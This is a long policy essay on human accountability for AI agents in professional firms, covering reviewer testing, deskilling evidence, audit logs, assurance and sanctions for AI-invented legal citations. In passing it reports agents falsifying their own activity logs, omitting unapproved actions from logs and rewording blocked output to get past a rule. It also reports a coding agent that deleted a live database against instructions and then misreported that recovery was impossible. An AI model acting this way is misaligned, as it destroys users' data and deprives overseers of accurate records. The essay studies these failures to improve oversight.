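Review time has similar problems. Very short times expose reviews that cannot have happened, such as the rejections that took Cigna's doctors 1.2 seconds each. Longer times are much less informative, because a file may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch, and an expert may need only two minutes for a simple tax return.

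People can also detect more without slowing down. When Becker and colleagues planted extra targets in their eye-tracking experiment, students' detection rate rose from 68% to 76%, but they spent no longer on the displays without a target and looked at no more items. In the two earlier experiments, students had slowed down slightly. So a manager can't infer detection from time spent, or the reverse, even though the two can rise together.

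A firm can set a minimum review time for each type of work and look into any review that takes less. It should also record which documents the reviewer opened, because a reviewer could spend twenty minutes on a tax return without ever looking at the client's bank records.

### Asking the signer to explain the work

A reviewer can find planted errors without understanding the whole file, but accountability includes the duty to explain it. To test whether reviewers can do this, a firm can pick a signed file at random and ask the person who signed it, without warning and without AI help, why they reached that conclusion. It can also ask which facts the conclusion depends on, which alternative they rejected and what they had to correct in the agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues propose similar audits of AI research.

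Theoretical computer scientists have recently tried a version of this. Feige reports in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that papers written almost entirely by AI tools and good enough for the field's major conferences are becoming more frequent. STOC, one of these conferences, responded with experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work.

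A video takes little enough effort that even a conference whose public list showed 1,665 submissions in November can require one from everyone. It puts a named person on record as claiming to understand the paper. But an author can rehearse a video, or read out a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. An audit partner who has to answer questions about a file in person, with the file closed, faces a much harder test.

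A live explanation can mislead. Articulate people can explain a wrong conclusion well, and a nervous junior may badly explain work that they understand. A signer may also understand a file without having checked it, because they may have learned the agent's reasoning and accepted it. Explanations are therefore a reasonable test of whether someone can answer for the work, but a poor test of whether they would have caught an error in it.

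### Whether people lose the skill

All these measures describe reviewers' current skill, which may fade if an agent does most of the work. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, because doctors who perform it already use a standard measure of performance, the *adenoma detection rate*. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

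Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for nearly 28 years on average.

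The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Critics have offered several other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspected that the study had not fully accounted for differences between the two groups of patients.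 She also noted that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Another result in the study supports this caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but if detection fell even with the AI's help, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without the AI, or the doctors may have become less careful on all days. In their reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

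A larger Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
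|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the results seem to rule out a fall as large as the Polish one, though the two studies used different measures. The results do not rule out a smaller fall.

The studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without the tool again. That would fit Osmani's suggestion that habits had changed. But it would offer little reassurance to a firm that uses its agents every day, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, would still be using AI.

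Nobody has shown that professionals permanently lose skill by working with AI, and the evidence that they lose it at all comes mainly from one disputed study. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes that finding as a signal that needs further testing. This uncertainty is a reason to measure how well professionals work without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. They think it is fine for people to practise some tasks less if the time goes to more useful ones, as long as they keep enough skill to notice when the AI misleads them.

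Firms can use blind re-performance to check, with little extra work, that reviewers can still catch errors. Each reviewer could redo a few items a month without the agent, which tests the finished work and keeps the reviewer in practice.

### Junior staff who never learned the task

An experienced auditor who stops checking invoices can lose the skill, but a trainee who starts after the agent arrives may never learn it. In a few years, the firm will still expect that trainee to review the agent's work. *AI in accountancy* (Herman, 2026) reports that research for the Scottish accountants' institute lists weaker training for junior staff among the pitfalls of generative AI.

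The Norwegian trial gives a hint of the problem. Its less experienced doctors found significantly more growths when they used AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep that advantage without it. But after adjustment for differences between patients, their performance without AI was about the same as at the start, even though they had gained more than a year of experience. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Still, a manager who saw only the AI-assisted results would have thought these doctors had become much better.

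A good general education does not seem to be enough either. In the KPMG study, critical thinking, domain knowledge and familiarity with AI did not clearly predict which staff would do better than the agent working alone. Staff who did worse than the agent scored as well on these measures as those who did best, and higher than those who accepted its work as it was. The most successful staff framed the problem themselves, applied relevant knowledge of the field and refined the agent's answers over several rounds. The study covered only new staff at one firm and did not test whether they could do the tasks unaided.

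A firm can set aside some work for trainees to learn from. A trainee could prepare every tenth tax return from the client's records before seeing the agent's version, then explain each difference to a supervisor. This is slower than letting the agent do it, and clients may reasonably refuse to pay for the extra hours. The trainee's version is also weaker evidence of the agent's accuracy than an experienced adviser's would be. Closed files with planted errors are good practice too, because the supervisor already knows the answers. In medicine, Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, want trainees to have regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence.

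None of the colonoscopy studies can show what happens to a profession after ten years. The Polish doctors had all trained before AI, and the Norwegian trainees had each done at least 100 examinations before the trial began. People who have never worked without an agent may be worse reviewers, or they may learn to check in ways their seniors did not.

### Competence standards

Professional bodies have begun to include AI in their competence requirements. In October 2026, the SRA opened a consultation on its statement of solicitor competence, which dates from 2015. Aspiring solicitors sit an exam based on the statement, and qualified solicitors must make sure they still meet it. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) reports that the proposals would require solicitors to keep up with technology, including AI, and check its output against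 primary resources when they do legal research. Following *Mazur*, a new section on supervision would also stress that supervisors must oversee the use of technology.

Checking against primary resources is the right habit, and including it in the statement lets the exam test it. But the proposals don't say how a firm would know that a solicitor can still do it five years later. Peter Fields and Michaela Hardwick, who described the KPMG study for Legal Futures, complain that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator has yet provided a practical way to assess whether a lawyer oversees AI effectively. The KPMG results make that gap more serious, because the qualities such statements usually list, including knowledge and critical thinking, did not predict who would improve on the agent's work.

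A regulator could help by keeping a bank of disguised files with known errors and lending them to firms. Small practices would benefit most, since a sole practitioner can't test themselves with errors they planted. A shared bank would also let the regulator compare firms, which it can't do if each firm chooses its own errors.

Some professionals will object to being tested at work like baggage screeners. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, expects staff and unions to resist, but argues that people who oversee AI should be measured as strictly as the AI. He writes that firms now demand full transcripts from an AI that answers customers' calls, but judge people doing the same job on occasional samples.

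The objection has some force. Constant monitoring can make people defensive, and a manager may read far too much into six results. But the results can also help reviewers by showing that the firm gave them too little time. Firms can keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by using team results to set workloads and drawing conclusions about individuals only when they have enough data to do it fairly.

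## Keep records and have them independently examined

If a tax return is wrong, a client or regulator will ask who decided what. The firm can't answer that from the results of planted errors, which only show how well a team reviews. It needs a record detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the decision. Because the firm controls most of that record, anyone who wants more than the firm's word needs an independent person to examine it.

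### What the record has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor must answer about an agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Existing tools often leave out retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell from it whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the rule.

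One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the firm logs. If the log omits recipients, for example, a reviewer can't use it to check whether client documents went only to permitted people.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with its reasoning and the plans it rejected. These records cover the agent well but include little about the people involved. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds who acted on the output, who could have overruled it and how things turned out.

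The entry below is for a fictional client of a fictional accounting firm.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Prepare client 4471's tax return for 2025–26. May read her folder and email her. May not submit. | Tax team's task form |
| Agent and version | Tax agent 3.2, model release of 2 October 2026, standard prompts version 14, approved for such returns on 9 October | Central software register |
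| Sources used | Last year's return, 12 monthly bank statements, employer's pay certificate, client's email of 10 November | Document store |
| Actions taken | Asked the client about a £6,200 receipt in January, accepted her reply that it was a repaid loan, drafted the return | Agent's log, with the emails also on the mail server |
| Control points reached | Stopped before treating a receipt above £5,000 as untaxed, and again before submission | Workflow system |
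| What the reviewer saw | On 12 November, from 14:05 to 14:31, Helen Price opened the draft, the client's email and the January statement. She did not open the other 11 statements. | Document store |
| Decision | Rejected the draft at 14:31, approved a corrected one at 16:10 | Workflow system, under her login |
| Reason | "Bank reference says FLAT 2 RENT. Client confirmed by phone that she has let her late mother's flat since January. Added £6,200 of rental income." | Helen Price |
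| Who could overrule her | The tax partner, whom she did not consult | Staff register |
| Outcome | Submitted 13 November. Receipt matches the approved version. | Tax authority's receipt |

An outsider can see from the entry that the agent accepted a wrong answer, that a control point referred it to Price, and that she corrected it using a bank reference the agent had already read. The entry also shows that she didn't open the February and March statements, though she had just learned that the client had a tenant and those statements were the obvious place to look for more rent. A £4,000 payment there would have fallen below the control point's £5,000 threshold, so if one turned up later, the firm would have to question whoever set the threshold as well as Price.

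### Why a log of clicks does not prove judgement

A record that said only "approved, H. Price, 16:10" would prove that somebody using her account pressed a button. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar case in which a fictional firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the only sign of approval is a confirmation logged by the agent's own chat window. Zhao treats this as evidence that something happened on a screen, and adds that even a properly authorised approval can't show what the approver understood.

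More detailed logs help, but like review times, they mostly reveal claimed reviews that could not have happened. Even if Price had opened all 12 statements, she might not have read them.

A written reason is better evidence, especially if it contains something that wasn't in the agent's draft, such as Price's phone call. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives an example in which a tool flags ledger entries whose values are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors find that the values are correct, and realise that the similar entries the tool didn't flag may be riskier. They examine those too, find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine, and record why they concluded that none was fraudulent.

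Making reviewers give a reason every time would probably spoil this evidence, because people who must explain 180 approvals a day will paste in a stock sentence or have an AI write one. Writing 180 reasons at two minutes each would also take six of the 60 hours that the ten reviewers in the earlier example have each day. A firm could ask for reasons only when someone rejects work, decides something at a control point, or approves one of a few randomly chosen items. Even a good reason shows only what the reviewer noticed, so the firm still needs planted errors and re-performance to learn what reviewers miss.

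### Why the agent should not keep the only log

*Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs. A common protection is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

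Zhao also proves that an examiner can't always tell from an agent's own log whether the agent left something out. Two versions of the same month could have identical logs, even though a person approved every email in one, while in the other the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. An examiner who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so any definite verdict would be wrong for one of them. The examiner needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of deliveries, which is why the right-hand column of Price's entry matters.

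Tamper-evident records need not slow the work down much. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing such a record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Privacy, privilege and storage

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each of 600 daily items produced five megabytes of records, the firm would accumulate about 750 gigabytes in a working year, which is cheap to store.

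The contents of the records are a bigger problem, because a full log of Price's case would hold a second copy of the client's bank statements that could also be stolen. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redaction, time limits on storage, or keeping only a summary of where information came from. A firm can also log a document's fingerprint and location instead of copying it. An examiner can then confirm which version the reviewer opened, as long as the original still exists. The records also track staff closely, so the firm should tell staff what it collects and who can see it.

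Lawyers must also protect privilege, a client's right to keep legal advice confidential even from a court. An agent's prompts and drafts may contain that advice. CCAB warns that putting confidential data into a public AI model can lead to a loss of privilege. Showing the log to an outside examiner could also put privilege at risk, and the firm cannot simply give it up because it belongs to the client. The firm should agree terms with clients first, or have the examiner work from closed files with the advice redacted.

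### What British audit guidance and EU law ask for

The FRC's 2025 guidance divides records between the firm's central files and the file for each audit. The firm records centrally what a tool does, when staff may use it, what training they get, how the tool was tested, and when each version was approved and retired. The audit team records in the audit file the version, data and prompts it used, why the tool suited this client, evidence of approval, and how the team used the output to reach its judgement. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally. This avoids copying the same test results into hundreds of files, and the FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time from work that would improve the audit.

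British auditing standards require a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. The team may not have to mention a tool on the file if the tool only drafted working papers and such an auditor could follow the basis for the audit report without knowing about the tool.

The guidance is not prescriptive, and it leaves two gaps when the tool is an agent. First, a team that runs a tool several times may decide whether to document every run or only the last. An agent can give different answers to the same question, so the undocumented runs may be the ones that disagreed. Second, the guidance covers documenting how the team used the output, but not which evidence the reviewer opened before accepting it.

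EU law focuses even more on the machine. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Only certain biometric identification systems must log which people verified the results.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams would present an organisation chart as evidence of this. Proper evidence would name the reviewer and set out what they may decide, what triggers their intervention, and whom they go to next.

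Much professional work will fall outside these duties, because CCAB expects most accounting and audit software to count as limited risk. The minimum period for keeping logs is also only six months, unless another law sets a different one. A client who receives bad pension advice may not find out for years, so a firm should keep the record for at least as long as the client could complain or sue.

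### How an examiner would test the claim

An examiner could not test a firm's assurance to clients that "Our people remain accountable for everything our agents do" as it stands. Zhao requires four things to be specified before anyone looks at the evidence: a policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The accounting firm could instead claim that, over six months, every agent-prepared return was approved before submission by a named adviser who had seen the client's records and could reject the work.

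Zhao adapted this method from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial statements. Before accepting the job, the examiner must establish that suitable criteria exist and that the necessary evidence is obtainable. There is no accepted set of criteria for human accountability, so the firm and examiner would have to write their own. They could begin with what a responsible person needs:

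| Criterion | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| One named person answers for each return | The system blocks submission without a name | Approvals matched to the tax authority's receipts |
| That person sees the client's records | The review screen links to them | The document store's access log |
| They have enough time | A workload plan | Hours worked compared with returns approved |
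| They can stop the agent | Their system permissions | A live test, and past rejections |
| They can find errors | A procedure for testing reviewers | Results from planted errors and re-performance |

The examiner first tests the controls' *design*, or whether they would work if everyone followed them. The examiner usually traces one return from the client's folder to submission, and perhaps tries to submit a test return without approval. The next test is of *operation*, or whether people did follow the controls throughout the six months. A firm could pass the design test on its first day with an agent, but the operation test requires some months of real work.

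To test what happens in practice, the examiner should sample returns from the tax authority's receipts and not the agent's log, because a return missing from the log could never be picked from it. The examiner also has to look for agents that aren't on the firm's register. In a survey cited by *Who Can Say No?*, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though the figure is rough and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

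Suppose the firm submitted 9,000 returns and the examiner checks 60 at random. If all 60 meet the criteria, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the returns fail, which still allows for about 440 failures. If one of the 60 fails, the limit rises to nearly 8%, or about 690 returns.

The examiner must then find out why that return failed. Perhaps the agent submitted it 11 minutes before the adviser logged her approval. If she had already approved it by phone, the fault is mainly in the record-keeping. If the agent could submit returns without approval, the control itself is broken, and the examiner can't dismiss the case as one slip in 60.

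Sometimes the record is missing. Zhao would call this case undecidable, because the adviser may have approved the return even though no evidence survives. Auditors are stricter when they test controls. Under ISA 530, their sampling standard, they count an item as a failure if they cannot test it by any suitable means. The stricter rule seems right for judging the firm's claim, since otherwise a firm could improve its results by losing records, but it would be unfair to use it to discipline the adviser.

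One proven exception makes a claim about "every" return false. The firm and examiner should therefore agree in advance on what failure rate would matter to clients, and the firm should word its claim to match.

Finally, the examiner gives an opinion. It is clean if everything was in order, and qualified if everything was in order with a limited exception, such as one office's reviewers being unable to open clients' records. If the failures are widespread, the opinion is adverse, and if there is too little evidence, the examiner declines to give one. A clean opinion covers only those six months and those criteria, so a firm that leaves out the last row of the table could get one even if its reviewers miss most errors.

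### Which examinations test people

An assurance engagement tests people only if its criteria require it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for managing AI. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution, which certifies organisations to the standard, told ICAEW that certification covers the organisation, while testing covers products. An assessor would ask whether the firm has a process for deciding what competence its reviewers need and for keeping evidence that they have it, but would not measure how many errors Helen Price finds. The certificate therefore doesn't prove to a client that somebody competent checked their tax return.

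A regulator can go further because it can demand files and question staff, but it doesn't always do so. When the FRC (2025) reviewed how the six largest audit firms certify automated tools, it studied the firms' processes and controls. Its routine inspections of individual audits are a better way to test people, because inspectors can compare the partner's conclusions with the evidence on file.

Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), predicts that after a failure the SRA will ask a solicitors' firm why it chose the system and what risks it identified when buying it. She regards checking output as a sign of reactive risk management, not as a primary control. She is right that a firm can't create evidence of careful selection after the event. But a firm may choose its agent carefully and still have reviewers who catch nothing, and a regulator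 that looked only at procurement would miss that problem.

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The firm might argue that harmful errors in tax returns are acceptably rare because the agent makes few, reviewers find most of those, and someone can correct the rest in time. To support the second step, it would give its reviewers' detection rate for planted errors and include the best objection, that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Of the four methods, only a safety case has to connect the reviewers' performance to the harm clients might suffer. Its weakness is that the firm usually writes the argument itself, so an outsider has to look for flaws in it before clients can rely on it.

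For a firm whose agents do high-stakes work, the best combination is probably a safety case to identify what has to be true for the work to be safe, and an assurance engagement to test whether those things are true. ISO certification is useful background and easier for clients to check.

### Who is qualified to examine

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know the field. The interviewees agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, how to apply it and who should certify assurers, and they warned that certification would not solve every problem. Some felt that standards help with consistency but limit what an assurer looks at.

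Anyone examining human accountability needs two more skills. They have to know the profession well enough to see that Price should have opened the February statement, and know how to measure people's performance, which is closer to psychology than to software testing. Few people will have all five skills. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* makes a similar point about ISO certification, that one person doesn't naturally have the necessary mix of skills. The obvious answer is to use a team, though that makes the examination expensive for a small practice.

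Buyers have little help telling good assurers from bad ones. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and describes the quality of what they sell as unclear. It cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurers also struggle to get information from clients, who fear revealing commercial secrets.

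The government considered certifying individual assurers, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals, because technical standards were too immature for the other two and a certificate might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It also thought that a regulated profession would be premature, so for now anyone can call themselves an AI assurer. A consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In September, BCS's deputy president said that the field's boundaries and career routes were still developing (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026).

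Accreditation is further along for ISO certificates. UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers, is developing a scheme to accredit those that certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001. This should make the certificates more reliable, but certification still won't test individual people.

### When the examiner also sells or uses agents

The large accounting firms have the most experience of assurance, but they also use agents, advise clients on them and sell assurance over them. CCAB's draft identifies a *self-review threat* when accountants use an AI system they helped to design without independent oversight. A firm that configured a client's agents and then gave an opinion on who answers for them would be judging its own work. Selling services also puts pressure on a firm's independence. In November 2026 the FRC warned audit firms not to overhype their use of AI to win extra work from clients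 (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*).

In *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem*, Deloitte argues that occasional tests give little confidence when agents make thousands of decisions a day. It wants clients to monitor agents continuously from their logs, and outside assurers to examine the governance framework instead of repeating technical tests. Deloitte sells AI assurance, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable because continuous monitoring would catch a sudden change that an annual sample might miss. However, an assurer who examined only the framework would be doing something close to ISO certification, and the logs would show when people intervened but not whether they were right. Assurers should therefore re-perform some of the work, as well as checking that the logs are complete, which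 Deloitte already expects.

Some examiners now use agents for the examination itself. *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) describes an American firm that offers external quality assessments by a team made up mostly of AI agents. Agents could sensibly match 9,000 receipts to 9,000 approvals, so examiners would not need to sample for that criterion. But they could also miss the same errors as the agents whose work they examine. Whoever signs the opinion has to meet the same criteria as the people under examination, because otherwise the examining firm would have the same accountability problem as the client.

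An examiner described as "third-party" may not be independent. Groves and colleagues use the term only for assurers who have no contract with the organisation they examine, and call those it hires "second-party". The government's roadmap uses "third-party" for firms that clients hire. A client should ask who chose the examiner, who pays it, what else it sells to the firm, and whether it supplied or configured any of the agents.

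A professional body could avoid much of the conflict of interest by appointing examiners itself and paying them from a levy on members. This would also be the most practical arrangement for sole practitioners, who can't afford a team from a large firm. The body would need its own safeguards, because it depends on its members' fees and may not want to find that many of them are signing work they haven't read.

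## Deal with failures through discipline, liability and insurance

When an error gets past every check, the professional may have to pay, face discipline or lose their licence. Professions rely on fear of these penalties to keep members careful. The best evidence on whether this works when members use AI comes from lawyers who cited invented cases, because judges publish their findings.

### The Ayinde judgment

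The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister in a housing claim cited five cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor pointed this out. The law centre that had hired the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI for her research.

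In the other case, worth £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 citations put to the court were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision carried the name of the judge dealing with the application.

The High Court said heads of chambers and managing partners must now take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone they lead understands and follows their duties when using AI. At future hearings of this kind, judges would ask whether leaders had done so. The court held that guidance alone was not enough; regulators and professional bodies had been publishing warnings since 2023.

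The judges also took care in assigning blame. They completely cleared the law centre's paralegal. She appeared to have written the reply to the council, but internal emails and notes of phone calls showed that she had passed on every query and followed instructions. They referred her supervisor to the SRA, partly over whether he had checked that the barrister was competent to do the work. The barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but the court did not start them. One reason was that it could not use such proceedings to examine the people who had trained and supervised her.

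### How many false citations courts have found

The fullest count of court cases involving AI hallucinations is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from around the world. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November.

Charlotin's figure counts any decision in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. People often misread it as the number of lawyers punished, but many of the parties had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, and the database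 can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

The mix is similar in Britain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of confirmed and suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear.

Some failures don't involve citations. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could.

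### What the courts did about them

Most sanctions are small. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as professional sanctions and 158 had a sum of money attached. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. These sums include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court went further in *Lnu v. Blanche* by suspending the lawyers from practising before it for six months, as well as fining them $2,500 each.

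English judges can order a lawyer to pay costs, refer them to their regulator or start contempt proceedings. If a lawyer deliberately deceives the court, the judge can refer the case to the police. The High Court said in *Ayinde* that a public reprimand would rarely be enough by itself.

How lawyers respond after someone finds an error also seems to affect the consequences. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the problem, and more common when they misled the court or blamed others. This may be partly because lawyers who own up quickly made less serious errors to begin with, but judges have also linked admitting errors to lighter consequences. The law firm Steptoe quotes an appeals court that saw "no upside to denying the use of generative AI".

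### Whether sanctions deter

The American numbers at first suggest that deterrence is not working. Vaquill counted four entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

But many more lawyers now use AI. The 2026 entries are on pace for about 460 over the year, 2.2 times the 2025 total. Over roughly the same period, the share of professional organisations using generative AI rose 1.8-fold in the Thomson Reuters survey. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fakes, so the rate of careless use may hardly have changed.

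The number of court cases involving citations invented by AI may be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. But he may still find more decisions from recent months, and the drop in invented citations could mean that more filings cite real cases that don't support the argument, an error that is harder to spot.

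Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate the effect of deterrence from that of better tools. Both groups use similar tools, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If sanctions work, the number of cases involving lawyers should fall faster. A researcher could check this in Charlotin's database, which records each case's date and type of party.

Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that American sanctions have failed. He draws on the theory that punishment deters people if it is certain, severe and swift. In the federal cases he collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, while one opponent spent more than $85,000 on fees and costs responding to fakes.

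A rough calculation supports him on severity. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, and one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to a $3,000 sanction. The expected penalty for not checking is then $30, so the sanction would have to reach $30,000 to make checking worthwhile on its own. Suspension and bad publicity probably deter lawyers more than fines do.

Rodriguez also wants to abolish the 21-day grace period for filings that cite authorities invented by AI. At present, an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing, and a lawyer who withdraws it in that time avoids sanctions. Abolishing the grace period would make punishment swifter and more certain, but it would also give lawyers less reason to correct a filing quickly, which is what courts most want them to do.

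Sanctions on individuals may not change how their firms work. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. He tried to correct them by removing the quotation marks. The court fined him $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* discusses sanctions against lawyers at another firm with written policies and an AI committee. If a policy is enough to protect a firm, the firm has little reason to find out whether anyone follows it. A better question, from *Ayinde*, is whether the firm's measures were practical and effective.

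Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone can look them up. If sanctions work only moderately well against invented citations, they probably do less to prevent errors that clients rarely discover, such as income that an agent left out of a tax return.

### The SRA's warning of August 2026

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, and some investigations continue. On 17 August 2026, the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, about false information in documents and solicitors who put clients' confidential details into AI tools.

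Solicitors who do not take proper account of the notice risk disciplinary action, although it creates no new rules. They should make sure every case they cite is genuine, relevant and traceable, and advances their argument. Supervisors may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Firms need effective systems and controls, and each firm's compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure the firm follows the rules.

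The SRA leaves firms to decide how to meet these standards. It gives no example of an agent that files or sends something by itself, and doesn't say how much review is adequate. A year earlier, the High Court said that more guidance would not solve the problem, so a lot will depend on whether the SRA disciplines firms as well as individuals.

Speakers at the Law Society's risk and compliance conference told firms to make AI an integral part of their risk policy, according to the Law Gazette. They pointed out that insurers read the same reports of misuse as the regulator.

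### Failures outside the courts

No judge checks the references in a consultant's report. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the Australian government the last instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report on the country's welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte's corrected version removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment and disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

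The refund compensated the client, but it didn't show other readers who had checked the references or why they missed the fakes. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) reported similar faults at one of Deloitte's main competitors.

An agent can do damage before anyone has a chance to check its work. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. That separation is a much stronger control than Lemkin's instruction, because the agent can't ignore it. If the data really had been lost, a refund of the subscription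 would have done little to make up for the loss.

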